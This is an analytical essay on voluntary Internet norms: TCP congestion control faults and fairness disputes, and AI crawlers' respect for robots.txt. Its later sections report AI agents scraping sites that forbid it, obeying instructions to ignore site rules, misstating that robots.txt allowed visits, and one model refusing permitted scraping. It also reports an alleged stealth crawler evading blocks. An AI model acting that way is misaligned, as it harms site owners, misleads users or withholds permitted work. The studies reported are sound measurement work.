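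Linux 1.0 had the worst fault. It often treated packets as lost far too early, and then resent every unacknowledged packet in one burst. One connection sent 317 packets, of which 117 were repeats, and the network dropped a fifth of them. Paxson thought the Internet could not have coped if every computer had run this version.

Solaris, Sun's later system, started with too short a retransmission timer. On a path from California to the Netherlands, where a round trip took 680 milliseconds, it sent almost as many repeats as new packets, and none of the repeats was necessary. The timer should have adjusted to the path, but the repeats prevented the clean round-trip measurements it needed.

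A third system, Trumpet Winsock, added TCP to Windows PCs. It skipped slow start at the beginning of a connection and after a timeout. It also threw away packets that arrived out of order, so the other computer had to resend them.

Paxson concluded that TCP is extremely difficult to implement correctly. All the systems with serious faults had independently written code, while those descended from Berkeley's code had mostly minor faults. Microsoft's version was also written independently, but he found nothing seriously wrong with it. The later Linux 2 had dropped the worst behaviour but still resent packets on weaker evidence of loss than the standard required.

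Vendors that copied Berkeley's code spread its errors as well as its restraint. Jacobson's algorithm increased the window by one packet per round trip, and Reno added an eighth of a packet for every acknowledgment. If the receiver acknowledges every packet, a 32-packet window produces 32 acknowledgments and grows by about five packets in that round trip instead of one. Growing from 16 packets to 32 takes a little over four round trips instead of sixteen. Engineers later judged the extra term too aggressive, but many vendors had already shipped it.

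With Paxson as editor, several engineers then collected such errors so that programmers could fix them. Paxson, Allman and colleagues (1999), in *Known TCP Implementation Problems*, list 18, including Reno's extra term and timers that start too short. The first three concern slow start, and each comes with a recording:

- A sender that should have opened with a single packet of 1,460 bytes sent six packets.
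- After a timeout, a sender that was entitled to two packets sent 19 in a row.
- A sender whose software had failed to set its opening window sent 61 packets at once.

The third fault was fairly widespread and came from Berkeley's own code. The software set the initial congestion window only when it read an optional field in the other computer's reply, so if the reply left the field out, the window kept an enormous starting value. Paxson and colleagues also suspected that some systems skipped slow start because they had no congestion window at all, and warned that adding one would take significant work.

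None of these faults looks like selfish design. Linux 1.0 and Solaris slowed their own users down by filling the path with repeated packets. Sun fixed Solaris with a patch, and the Linux developers fixed theirs with a major revision. Programmers on minor systems could have tuned their software to gain an advantage, as the table suggests they should, but their mistakes hurt its performance. The harm to their own users can explain why Sun and the Linux developers fixed those faults. It explains less about the 61-packet burst, which makes a transfer faster on an uncongested path.

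The recordings support one part of the vendor explanation. Few groups were writing TCP code, so one researcher could examine most of it and tell the programmers what was wrong, and a single patch then improved every machine that installed it. But the recordings weaken the explanation as a whole, because the Internet kept working while some popular systems ignored parts of the rules.

### Is congestion control an institution?

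In a later paper, *On incremental deployability*, Avramopoulos (2018) argues that vendors keep TCP's restraint going. Avramopoulos calls congestion control an institution, which the economist Douglass North defined as a constraint that people devise to shape their dealings with one another. This constraint is written in code that the typical user lacks the expertise to alter, but that operating-system makers such as Microsoft and Apple, and content providers such as Google, can easily change. If the code survives, Avramopoulos argues, these companies have chosen to keep it in response to their incentives.

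He compares the arrangement with those that communities develop for managing common resources, which had also puzzled economists. He notes that researchers had proposed ways for the network to restrain aggressive senders, but nobody used them in practice. He therefore treats the companies' conduct as the thing to explain, and attributes it to the conditional cooperation described earlier, in which each company holds back as long as the others do.

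The idea of an institution points to the right people, but each player in his game is a single connection. A vendor chooses one algorithm, perhaps once a decade, for all its customers' connections on every kind of link.

His claim that the code has remained intact also needs qualifying. By 2018 Linux had changed its default congestion-control algorithm twice and Google had introduced BBR, so only the general practice of slowing down remained.

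Congestion control is also much easier to change than other parts of the Internet's core. Avramopoulos argues that secure routing failed because it lacked early benefits. A network that adopts it alone bears the expense but is no safer until enough others join. A sender that adopts a new congestion control algorithm benefits immediately, and the receiving computer needs no new software. No technical barrier stops operating-system vendors from abandoning the old rules, so if they still follow them, they must have a continuing reason to do so.

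### Why did nobody sell a booster?

Felten thought the vendor explanation failed because other companies could have sold add-ons that cheat. Part of the answer is that such an add-on would have done little for home users. The sender's software sets the speed, and for a download the sender is a distant server. Replacing the TCP code on a home PC would mostly have sped up uploads, and in 2003 those were limited by a slow uplink that the owner already had to themselves.

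FlashGet and similar programs sped up downloads without changing TCP. They opened parallel connections, which an ordinary program can do without an administrator's permission. They were the obvious way for a home user to get faster downloads, and they were on the market when Felten wrote.

Companies that control both ends of a transfer can also buy commercial accelerators. IBM's Aspera, which businesses use to move large files, replaces TCP with its own protocol. It largely ignores lost packets, so random losses on a long path don't slow it down, but it reduces its rate when packets start to queue. In the earlier surveys' terms, it still slows down for congestion, though by a different method from standard TCP.

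Brutal, the congestion control algorithm in Hysteria, is a closer match for the product Felten had in mind. Hysteria is an open-source proxy program designed largely for getting past Internet censorship. The user tells Brutal how fast the connection is, and it sends at that rate. When packets go missing, it sends faster to make up for them, which is the opposite of what Jacobson's rule does. At a target of 50 Mbit/s with 10% loss, it would send at 50/0.9, or about 55.6 Mbit/s. This keeps the connection usable if the losses come from interference or deliberate disruption, but makes congestion worse if they come from a full queue.

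Hysteria's users often have the long, lossy paths on which standard TCP is slowest, so they gain much more from it than someone with a good home connection would. They also have to run or rent a server, because Hysteria must run at both ends. The web-server surveys would not find these servers, because private proxies do not respond to outside probes. Brutal therefore shows that people will write and use software that does not slow down for congestion, but not how common such software is.

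### Ways round the kernel

The kernel controls sending speed only for TCP. A program can instead send packets through UDP, a simpler protocol with no congestion control, and build its own transport on top, as BitTorrent does with uTP. Until recently, a custom protocol was useful only between two copies of the same program, because web servers used TCP.

QUIC removes much of this limitation. It runs over UDP, and many large websites now accept it from anyone's browser. QUIC puts congestion control inside the application, so the developers of browsers and server programs have to write the algorithm themselves. This brings back the problem Paxson found in the 1990s. The mismatched versions of CUBIC described earlier show that programmers working independently still produce different behaviour from the same published algorithm.

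With QUIC, a few browser makers and large content companies set the congestion-control defaults that a few operating-system vendors used to set. Most users still don't choose. A person who uploads a video through a browser gets the algorithm the browser's maker picked, just as they used to get their operating-system vendor's. Google is both a browser maker and one of the largest senders of data, so it can gain directly from an algorithm that takes more than its share of bandwidth, whereas an operating-system vendor gains only through its customers.

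Linux has become easier to modify. A facility called eBPF lets an administrator load small programs, including congestion control algorithms, into a running kernel. Previously, adding a new algorithm usually meant kernel programming and a compiler. Linux checks each eBPF program before running it to prevent crashes and illegal memory use, but an algorithm that never slows down could pass.

### Congestion control written to order

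Even with eBPF, someone has to write the congestion-control algorithm. In the peer-reviewed paper *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control*, Zhang, Bagheri and Xu (2025) tried using a language model to write it. Their system, NECC, is for people who stream live video from home and want to protect the stream from other traffic on their line.

One language model chats with the user about the video and the connection speed and turns the answers into numbers, so a request for a 2K stream at 60 frames a second over an 80 Mbit/s uplink becomes a minimum of 16 Mbit/s. A second model then rewrites an existing Linux algorithm (Reno, CUBIC, Vegas or Illinois) to meet that target. The researchers had it modify working code because language models do worse at writing long programs from scratch, a problem human programmers also had with TCP in the 1990s.

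The instructions to the second model include two safety limits. The stream may use no more than a set share of the home connection, half in the examples. If cumulative packet loss passes 5%, the new algorithm must slow down as the original would, even if the stream then falls below its minimum.

NECC has the model generate several versions at once and scores each out of 100. A version earns 20 points for compiling and 20 for passing the kernel's check. It then runs on an emulated network, where it can earn 20 points each for reaching the minimum speed, staying under the cap and slowing down under persistent loss. NECC sends any errors back to the model, which tries again.

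Most first attempts were poor. Of 30 versions of CUBIC that GPT-4o wrote at the best setting, 22 changed an unsuitable part of the code and 27 calculated the speed incorrectly. Feedback helped a good deal. The best version of Vegas in the first batch scored 80. After two rounds of corrections, at least one version scored 100, though others still failed some network tests. A typical program cost about seven US cents in model fees, and each round of emulation took about five minutes.

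The researchers then streamed a game at 30 Mbit/s over an emulated 60 Mbit/s line, with up to four other TCP transfers competing. Picture quality was unsatisfactory with ordinary CUBIC whenever the line was congested, but stayed good throughout with the customised version. With four competitors, equal shares would be 12 Mbit/s each. A stream that holds 30 Mbit/s leaves the others 7.5 each, so the customised version is not TCP-friendly by the usual definition.

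This may be harmless on a home line, because the competing transfers belong to the same household, which asked for the stream to come first. NECC assumes that the home connection is the bottleneck. If the congestion is on a link that many households share, the same code would take bandwidth from neighbours who had not agreed to give the stream priority.

The 5% limit would protect them poorly. By the approximation given earlier, a standard TCP connection with a 50-millisecond round trip and 5% loss runs at about 0.9 Mbit/s. NECC's rules would let the stream keep sending at 30 Mbit/s, more than 30 times as fast, until losses passed 5%.

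Counting losses cumulatively also delays the response. Suppose the count covers the whole connection, and a stream has run for an hour without loss at 30 Mbit/s, sending about 9 million packets. If congestion then causes the path to drop half the stream's packets, the cumulative loss would not reach 5% until the stream had sent another million, nearly seven minutes later. A standard sender would slow down within a few round trips.

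Zhang and colleagues describe NECC as exploratory and plan to add further safety requirements before wide deployment. They have tested it only in emulation, with models from 2024, and did not try to produce an algorithm that ignores congestion. But both limits are lines in a prompt. The code and prompts are public, so anyone can reuse them without those lines. The result would still pass the kernel's check, and the user would need only administrator rights on their own computer and enough money for a few attempts.

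## Did IETF norms and the fear of a bad name restrain anyone?

The makers of minor operating systems had the most to gain from an aggressive TCP, yet the faults in their TCPs look like mistakes rather than cheating. Perhaps their programmers accepted the IETF's rules as the proper way to build a sender, or perhaps they feared what other engineers would think if they broke them. The two motives are hard to separate because the IETF cannot fine or disconnect anyone, so a firm that ignores its documents risks only its reputation.

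### From private complaints to a published rule

When Nagle described congestion collapse in 1984, he could still raise the problem with the people responsible. He worked for Ford Aerospace, whose network connected to the ARPANET, the research network from which the Internet grew. He had repeatedly seen a few badly behaved ARPANET computers clog the gateways (now called routers) between networks, and had privately contacted the computers' administrators. He did not record what came of it.

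Private contact was no help in an emergency. Late in 1983 a faulty ARPANET computer began resending one packet as fast as the network would accept it. Ford's gateway kept sending back requests to slow down, but the computer did not respond to them. Ford's network was effectively cut off from the ARPANET for several hours, until the computer crashed. In a memo that set no standard, Nagle suggested that gateways might disconnect any machine that ignored such requests, though he conceded that detecting one would be hard.

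In 1985 Nagle wrote that cooperation would require social pressure, which he thought was difficult to apply in a distributed system. Telephone companies had a similar problem with machines that rapidly redialled busy numbers, and some countries, including Brazil, had banned the machines. Nagle thought such bans worked only where the authority was strong enough relative to the users.

In *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, Floyd and Fall (1998) wrote that the Internet was no longer a small, closely knit community and that nobody could rely on every developer to include congestion control. They did see some social pressure to include it. Engineers increasingly agreed that the Internet's survival depended on congestion control, so a company whose product lacked it might be blamed for degrading the network, which would be bad for business. But Floyd and Fall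 thought this concern for reputation was not enough.

Their argument drew on Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation*, a book about when cooperation lasts. Floyd and Fall reasoned that cooperation between senders would be stable only if nobody gained in the long run by abandoning it. Users could not punish one another because they didn't know whom they were competing with. The incentive therefore had to come from the routers, and Floyd and Fall proposed that a congested router should check its largest flows and restrict any that failed one of these tests:

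- **TCP-friendliness.** The flow must not send faster than any standard TCP connection could at the current rate of packet loss.
- **Responsiveness.** If packet loss rises more than fourfold, the flow must cut its rate by at least 10%. This is lenient, because a standard TCP connection would halve its rate.
- **Disproportionate share.** If n flows are losing packets, no flow should account for more than ln(3n)/n of the traffic while also sending fast for the current loss rate. The limit is 90% of the traffic with two flows and 34% with ten.

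Routers could not easily apply the TCP-friendliness test because the speed of a standard TCP connection depends on its round-trip time, which a router does not know. The test was therefore useful mainly on links so long that they made up most of a path's delay. Routers did not generally apply such tests, so the written rule had to work without them. Floyd (1999) wrote of voluntary cooperation in *On the Evolution of End-to-end Congestion Control in the Internet*, a talk to engineers, "It has mostly worked so far, but how well will it scale?"

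### What Floyd asked of senders in 2000

Floyd set out the norm in RFC 2914, which the IETF published as a "Best Current Practice". She wrote that any sender without reserved bandwidth should slow down when the network drops its packets. Senders could depart from Jacobson's algorithm by raising and cutting their rates by different amounts, or by calculating the rate from a formula, as long as they stayed TCP-friendly. In Floyd's first draft, from October 1999, fair sharing depended on senders running "basically the same" algorithms, but by publication she had loosened this to "compatible" ones.

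She gave three reasons for slowing down: preventing congestion collapse, sharing fairly, and improving the sender's own performance.

She feared the kind of collapse in which packets cross one congested link and a later link then drops them. She illustrated it with a simulation in which three TCP connections share a 1.5 Mbit/s link with one sender that never slows down. That sender's packets must then cross a second link of only 128 kbit/s. The table converts her percentages into speeds.

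| Sent by the sender that never slows (kbit/s) | Delivered for that sender | Delivered for the three TCP connections together | Part of the shared link doing useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 126 | 1,310 | 96% |
| 390 | 126 | 970 | 73% |
| 790 | 126 | 570 | 46% |
| 1,310 | 126 | 170 | 20% |
| 1,970 | 126 | 36 | 11% |

Beyond about 130 kbit/s, the aggressive sender gains nothing by speeding up and ruins the link for everyone else. Equal shares at the router protect the others reasonably well from one such sender. But in a simulation by Floyd and Fall with three such senders and one TCP connection, useful traffic fell to 10% of normal with an ordinary queue and to 35% with equal shares. As in McCullough and colleagues' example, senders have to slow down even if routers enforce fairness.

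The argument from self-interest is weaker, as Floyd explained. A sender that slows down on a link with few users reduces its own delay and losses, but on a link with very many users, its delay and losses hardly depend on its own rate. A sender therefore has the least to gain from slowing down on the busiest links, where restraint matters to the most people.

Floyd also described how the norm might fail. A vendor could make its software deliberately more aggressive and advertise a "faster TCP". Its rivals would have to respond, and the competition would continue until effectively no congestion control was left and the Internet was chronically congested. Browser makers could start a similar race without changing TCP, by opening more connections.

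That second race had already begun by April 1999, when Floyd noted that many browsers opened four connections at once to the same place. The standard for the web's main protocol, published two months later, included a limit of two open connections per server for programs serving a single user. A later revision dropped the number. Browser makers were few, well known and easy to test, so concern for their reputation had a good chance of restraining them, but the limit still didn't last.

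Nagle's two papers, Floyd's document and the IETF documents that followed contain no penalties. The nearest thing to a sanction is a 1998 warning, which Floyd quotes, that designers of certain new protocols would face "a great burden of proof" if those protocols were more aggressive than TCP. That burden applied only if they wanted the IETF to publish the design, and anyone could run it without the IETF's permission.

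### How the IETF loosened the rule

In 2007 the IETF published guidelines for judging new algorithms as RFC 5033, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*. Floyd and Allman (2007) acknowledged there that the standard algorithms had proved inadequate in some settings, such as high-speed networks. Researchers had developed many alternatives that departed significantly from the IETF's principles, and these could affect other people's traffic, so the IETF had to "proceed with caution".

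Its replacement, RFC 9743, also titled *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, eds., 2025), acknowledges that CUBIC and BBR both spread widely without an RFC, which showed that publication does not control deployment. CUBIC already carried a significant fraction of the Internet's connections when the IETF first received a description of it in 2015. The IETF published it as an informational RFC in 2017 and as a proposed standard in 2023, when it had been the Linux default for about fifteen years.

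Duke and Fairhurst list criteria for the IETF to weigh, and say that these are not hard requirements. Several concern how an algorithm behaves among its own kind:

- Under extreme and lasting congestion, it should either stop sending or fall back to one packet per round trip and then wait longer and longer between packets.
- It should avoid causing very high packet loss.
- It should try not to keep long queues in the network. The standard algorithms, Reno and CUBIC, fail this one.

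Engineers must test a new algorithm against the IETF's standard ones and check whether it could starve them. They should count added delay and packet loss as harm, as well as lost bandwidth. But a new algorithm doesn't have to be strictly friendly to Reno or CUBIC, and there are generally no numerical limits on the harm it may do. An algorithm that does significant damage to standard traffic "might be suspect", whereas under the 2000 rule it would have been considered a significant threat to the Internet.

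BBR was only one reason for the loosening. Duke and Fairhurst point to HighSpeed TCP, an algorithm for fast paths that the IETF had already published as an experiment even though it is not always Reno-friendly. Floyd, the leading advocate of TCP-friendliness, had made an exception to it herself when she wrote that specification in 2003, more than a decade before BBR appeared.

The 2025 rules also favour large companies. An algorithm without evidence from Internet-scale use has to accept experimental status, and experimental algorithms should not be anyone's default. A designer who has already deployed and measured an algorithm at that scale may apply directly for a standard if the data show that it is safe. A company with enough servers can therefore collect the evidence before it asks for approval, as Google did with BBR. Duke's job at Google could suggest a conflict of interest, but Fairhurst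 works at the University of Aberdeen and the document represents the IETF's general agreement. The document also names the first version of BBR as an algorithm that failed the packet-loss criterion.

### The 2010 dispute over slow start

Floyd had listed the number of packets a sender may transmit at the start of a connection among the matters that the IETF should decide, because it could affect the whole network. In 2002 the IETF raised this limit from two to about three full-sized packets.

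In November 2010 a programmer, Ben Strong, accused Google and Microsoft of cheating on slow start. He had recorded the packets their sites sent when he requested pages, and he reported on his blog that Google's server opened with more packets than the standard allowed and that Microsoft's appeared to skip slow start. A few page loads recorded by one person can't show how widely either company did this, but both had an incentive to, because a larger opening window loads pages faster. A ten-packet page takes three round trips from an opening window of three (three packets, then six, then the last one) and one round trip from a window of ten. With a 50-millisecond round trip, the larger window saves a tenth of a second per page.

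Earlier that year, Google's engineers had already publicly proposed that the IETF raise the limit to ten packets, and had published results from trials on Google's own servers. The larger window cut average response times by about 10% and slightly increased resending. Linux adopted ten packets as its default in 2011. The IETF published the new limit as RFC 6928, labelled experimental, in April 2013, when it was already the normal setting on many servers.

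The IETF changed its limit to match what Google wanted and Linux was already doing, but Google did go through the IETF's process. It measured the extra packet losses as well as the speed, published both, and gave other engineers a chance to object. Fear of Strong's headline can't explain this, because Google made its proposal before the headline appeared. Some of the conduct Strong objected to was unavoidable, since a company can't test a larger window on live traffic without exceeding the old limit.

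If Strong read the recordings correctly, Microsoft's server skipped slow start, which a limit of ten packets doesn't permit, so the norm neither restrained the company nor changed to accommodate it.

The new limit also left out a safeguard that Floyd had suggested in 1999, when she thought larger initial windows might have to wait until several connections to the same destination could share one congestion window. Browsers kept opening several connections, each with its own window, which multiplies the effect of the larger limit.

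### BBR and its critics

Google also deployed BBR before the IETF had reviewed it. The company contributed the code to Linux in 2016, and according to Duke and Fairhurst, an IETF draft first described it in 2018. In 2025 they still called BBR an internal Google research project, although it was widely used by then at Google and elsewhere.

BBR's designers did not openly reject the norm. Brown and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the designers had meant BBR to be TCP-friendly, but that later tests had shown it was not. In the tests described earlier, one BBR connection competing with 16 CUBIC connections took a share of at least 35%, while Floyd and Fall's limit for a disproportionate share would have been about 23%. A router that applied their test might well have restricted the BBR connection, depending on how much packet loss there was.

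Part of the trouble was that keeping queues short conflicted with competing against CUBIC. A sender that backs off when delay rises, as LEDBAT does, is crowded out by CUBIC. Brown and colleagues write that the wish to avoid this strongly influenced BBR's design, at the expense of TCP-friendliness. LEDBAT's designers accepted it because their traffic could wait, but Google wanted BBR for time-sensitive traffic.

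Researchers criticised BBR for taking too much bandwidth from CUBIC and for harming its own traffic. When several connections running the first version shared a bottleneck with a small buffer (less than about one and a half times the data the path can hold in transit), they caused sustained packet loss.

According to Duke and Fairhurst, later versions of BBR fixed the loss problem. The unfairness has been harder to remove. Huston (2024), chief scientist at the Asia-Pacific address registry APNIC, followed it through three versions in *Bytes from IETF 120*. The second version reacted to packet loss and to routers' congestion warnings, and probed for capacity less aggressively. In his trace, it shares a link with CUBIC roughly equally. Google released a third version in 2023, meant to improve coexistence further. In a 2024 test on a 100 Mbit/s link, however, one connection running the third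 version competed about as aggressively as 16 CUBIC connections, much like the first version. Against a single CUBIC connection, it quickly took much of the link, and the gap was wider when the router sent congestion warnings.

That was a laboratory test on one link, and Huston's traces for the three versions come from links of very different speeds, so this evidence doesn't prove that the third version is less fair than the second. It does suggest that complaints about packet loss had a more lasting effect than complaints about unfairness. Google's own transfers suffered from the losses, so the company had a selfish reason to fix them. The unfairness slowed other people's transfers, and the improvement in fairness was either reversed or works only under some conditions.

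The norm did not stop Google from deploying BBR. It may have influenced the revisions, since Google had little selfish reason to release a version that took less bandwidth from CUBIC. It certainly affected how Google described its work. The company claimed that the original version was TCP-friendly and gave fairness to older algorithms as an aim of the third, in both cases treating such fairness as something a respectable design should have. The IETF stopped asking for strict friendliness, but it had been moving that way since before BBR existed, as its exception for HighSpeed TCP shows.

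Brown and colleagues doubted that any version of the norm could be repaired. They proposed that when a link between networks is full, each customer's contract with its provider should determine its share, whatever algorithm it runs. Many commercial routers were already equipped to do this. But the benefits would come only after wide adoption, and they did not know who would adopt the scheme first.

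### Did it matter that the engineers knew one another?

Nagle expected cooperation to work among small numbers, and the engineers who wrote TCP's rules were a small group. Brown and colleagues trace TCP-friendliness to discussions in the End-to-End Task Force, a circle of Internet researchers, and name Floyd as the idea's most forceful advocate. The same few people also took part in informal enforcement. Floyd worked with Padhye on the tool that tested web servers in 2001, and Allman, her co-author in 2007, had helped Paxson compile the list of faulty TCP implementations for vendors to fix. A programmer who got TCP wrong in the 1990s had a fair chance of hearing about it from the people who had written the rules.

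IETF norms and the fear of a bad name could explain restraint among the makers of minor systems better than market share does. A small vendor's customers would have gained from an aggressive TCP, but its programmers wanted their software to work with everyone else's and would have been embarrassed to find it on Paxson's list. The timing fits this explanation less well, because Floyd and Fall thought the close community had gone by 1998, yet Brown and colleagues say most of the public Internet stayed TCP-friendly for more than twenty years. Either the group that wrote TCP code stayed small long after the number of users had exploded, or the restraint did not depend on programmers knowing each other.

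None of these participants describes an engineer who wanted to ship an aggressive TCP but gave in to colleagues' disapproval. The closest example is Nagle's messages to administrators, which concerned computers that were misbehaving, perhaps by accident. Floyd and Fall said in general terms that social pressure gave vendors a reason for restraint, but they didn't name a vendor that responded to it. Such an episode might leave no trace, since surveys don't include products that were never shipped, but without a recorded case the explanation is only plausible.

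BBR also shows that a close community can release a firm from a norm. Van Jacobson, who designed the original restraint in 1988, co-wrote BBR. Engineers could dismiss an unknown company that shipped an aggressive sender as careless or greedy, but they could hardly say that of Jacobson. His standing may have made the departure easier to accept, though nobody has tested this.

Opinion inside the IETF had shifted as well. At its July 2024 meeting, someone told Huston that engineers should never have called the subject congestion control, and that "performance optimisation" would have been a better emphasis. Huston suspected that people would judge the newer algorithms by how far they outperform CUBIC as well as how fairly they share the network. Floyd had warned in 2000 against vendors who would boast of a "faster TCP".

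### Senders with no name to lose

A bad name can deter a sender only if somebody notices the cheating and knows whom to blame. Outside researchers can do both for a popular website. The IETF's approval could improve the reputation of a company such as BitTorrent, which took its new transport protocol there while providers were accusing it of clogging their networks. Someone who runs a private proxy for a few friends has no public reputation to improve.

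A cheat can also hide behind several addresses. In 1985 Nagle pointed out that a malicious computer could put many different source addresses on its packets and pass for many computers, which would defeat the separate queues he was proposing. The same trick would defeat a reputation system, because the cheat could drop each false address once it had a bad reputation.

Floyd thought the network could tolerate a few such senders. The Internet combines so many flows that a handful of cheats pose little risk. The danger would come if many computers evaded congestion control.

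Large numbers of small senders would probably need to get their aggressive software from a supplier, who could be identified by name or at least by a project page. Concern for reputation might therefore restrain the supplier even though it could not affect the users, but that depends on whose opinion the supplier cares about. Hysteria's developers publish Brutal openly, and people who need to evade censorship have reason to be grateful for it. BitTorrent's users celebrated uTP when they thought it bypassed their providers' controls.

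Commercial suppliers face the same divided audience. Floyd's account of a race between vendors assumes that customers will reward the aggressive product, and large customers did reward BBR. Many content delivery companies quickly adopted the first version, which Huston attributes to its advantage over competing traffic. Researchers were criticising that same behaviour as unfair.

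## Have AI crawlers kept to a voluntary rule?

Like congestion control, the robots.txt file is a voluntary rule that Internet software has followed for decades. Since 1994, website owners have used it to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages to leave alone. Search engines mostly complied, but AI companies have a more mixed record. Some of their crawlers obey the file, others never read it, and many site owners now also block crawlers.

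### How the file works

*The case for the robots exclusion protocol* traces the idea to Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose site was being overwhelmed by crawlers. The protocol uses a file called robots.txt at the top level of a website. Each group of lines in the file names one or more crawlers and lists the parts of the site they may or may not visit. An asterisk stands for every crawler and a slash for the whole site, so the lines "User-agent: *" and "Disallow: /" mean that no crawler should visit any part of the site. A cooperative crawler downloads the file first, finds the group that applies to it, and skips the pages the group rules out.

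Nothing forces a crawler to obey robots.txt. The file became a proposed standard only in 2022, when the IETF published *RFC 9309*. Under that standard, crawlers are "requested to honor" the file's rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". A web server sends a page to a crawler that ignores the file just as it would to one that has permission. The server also can't be sure which crawler is making a request, because a crawler identifies itself in the User-Agent header, a line of text sent with each request, and its operator can put any name there.

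Robots.txt spread widely even though following it is voluntary. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, reports that 94% of about 12.9 million websites had the file in July 2025. According to *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024), all the major search engines generally respected it. They seldom had much to lose by complying, because most site owners wanted to appear in search results.

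Site owners' requests changed once AI companies began collecting text to train models. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger replacement, reports that restrictions on AI crawlers were almost nonexistent in April 2023. A year later, they covered more than 5% of the text in large training collections and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

### Do AI crawlers obey it?

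AI companies fetch pages to train models, build search indexes and answer users' questions, often with a different crawler for each purpose. OpenAI's are called GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. Crawlers with declared names have a better record than those without. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which AI bots complied moderately well with robots.txt and another in which the major AI crawlers generally respected it. Some apparent violations came from impostors who sent requests under a well-known crawler's name.

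*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers varied the robots.txt rules at one institution and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely requested the file.

Commercial figures are consistent with this. TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge bots for access, found that the share of bots ignoring robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to nearly 13% by mid-2025, according to TinyFish's *a text file and a handshake*. TollBit profits when publishers worry about crawlers. The rise may also partly reflect new bans, because a crawler that never reads the file breaks no rule until a site bans it.

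Chen and colleagues tested the fetchers that retrieve pages in response to a user's question. Between September and November 2026 they put pages on two of their own websites, asked AI services about them, and logged every request. Each page's address included a tag that identified the service, even if the fetcher gave a false name. The table gives the results for three companies.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
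|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the User-Agent header | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | an ordinary browser's |
| Requested robots.txt | no | within the hour before 99.9% of page requests | none identified |
| Typical requests per question | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Requests after a temporary server error | 3–8 | 1 | 5–7 |
| Requests after "forbidden" or "not found" | 1 | 1 | 4–14 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, but their test does not establish this. Their file gave every crawler permission, so the test could show which crawlers read it but not which would have obeyed a ban. They also could not recognise a robots.txt request from xAI, because the fetcher chooses that address itself and leaves out the tag needed to identify the request.

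The conclusion is safer for OpenAI because its own documentation says that a person starts each of these fetches, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Anthropic claims no such exemption, and xAI's documentation does not address the matter. RFC 9309 covers automated clients and doesn't mention user-triggered fetches, so OpenAI can disregard robots.txt for them without clearly breaking the standard.

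The researchers also tested Retry-After, a header that an overloaded server uses to tell a client how long to wait. It is the web's closest equivalent to a dropped packet. They attached a ten-second wait to "service unavailable" and "too many requests" errors, and no service waited ten seconds and then tried again. OpenAI retried too early after the first error and gave up after the second. Anthropic gave up after both, which puts less load on the server than waiting and retrying would. xAI sent its usual overlapping requests. As with robots.txt, web standards don't require clients to comply.

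Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, looked for crawlers that don't announce themselves. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, and showed each visitor different details. One crawler might read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later answered "Los Angeles", its information must have come through the second crawler. The method worked for 18 of 22 chatbots, and six of those used content that had gone to a visitor posing as an ordinary browser.

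After two months, Seiden and colleagues took ten of the sites offline and banned all crawlers from the other ten through robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots went on returning content from both groups. Content from the offline sites must have come from stored copies, and content from the banned sites could have too, so the researchers accept that their result doesn't prove any crawler broke the rules. They also found that ten chatbots relied on content collected by the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave. An owner who wants to stay out of those chatbots may have to leave the search engines too.

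### When the user decides

Anyone can now build a crawler by connecting an AI model to a tool that downloads web pages. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models such a tool and asked each to scrape the front pages of 1,626 popular websites that prohibit scraping. It varied the wording of the request, and ran a similar test in which people chose whether to press a "scrape" button. The table shows how often the models and the people did not scrape a site that prohibits it.

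| | Plain request | Request with links to the site's rules | Full text of the rules and a legal warning | Instruction to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | near 0% | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | near 0% | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | near 0% | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 11% | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | near 0% | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
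| Qwen3 Max | near 0% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| People | 48.9% | 57.3% | 65.1% | not tested |

When the request included links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 83% of the time, but still scraped about six in seven prohibited sites. Claude's 99.7% is less impressive than it looks because, when told to ignore the rules, it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that did not prohibit scraping.

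These percentages combine obedience to robots.txt with obedience to terms of service. Only 602 of the 1,626 sites prohibited scraping in robots.txt, and the rest prohibited it in their terms. When agents gave a reason for a violation, about 70% of the time they said robots.txt allowed the visit, and they disregarded the terms. Imperial and colleagues also counted a site as prohibiting scraping if its robots.txt banned one AI crawler by name. A file that bans only ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, doesn't apply to a home-made agent, so some of the recorded violations may have complied with the file. The test does show that an agent's restraint can depend heavily on how its user words the request.

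### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known accusation against an AI company came from Cloudflare, which sells websites protection against bots. Cloudflare claimed in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025) that Perplexity, an AI search service, first visited sites under its declared name, then changed the name and the networks its requests came from if a site blocked it. Cloudflare also said that Perplexity's crawlers ignored robots.txt or sometimes didn't fetch it.

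Perplexity rejected this account, according to The Verge Today's *Perplexity stealth crawling cloudflare ai bots report*. It said its agents fetch pages only when a user makes a specific request, and only the content that request needs. It also said Cloudflare had confused its traffic with 3 to 6 million unrelated daily requests from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service for AI agents, and that it used BrowserBase only occasionally.

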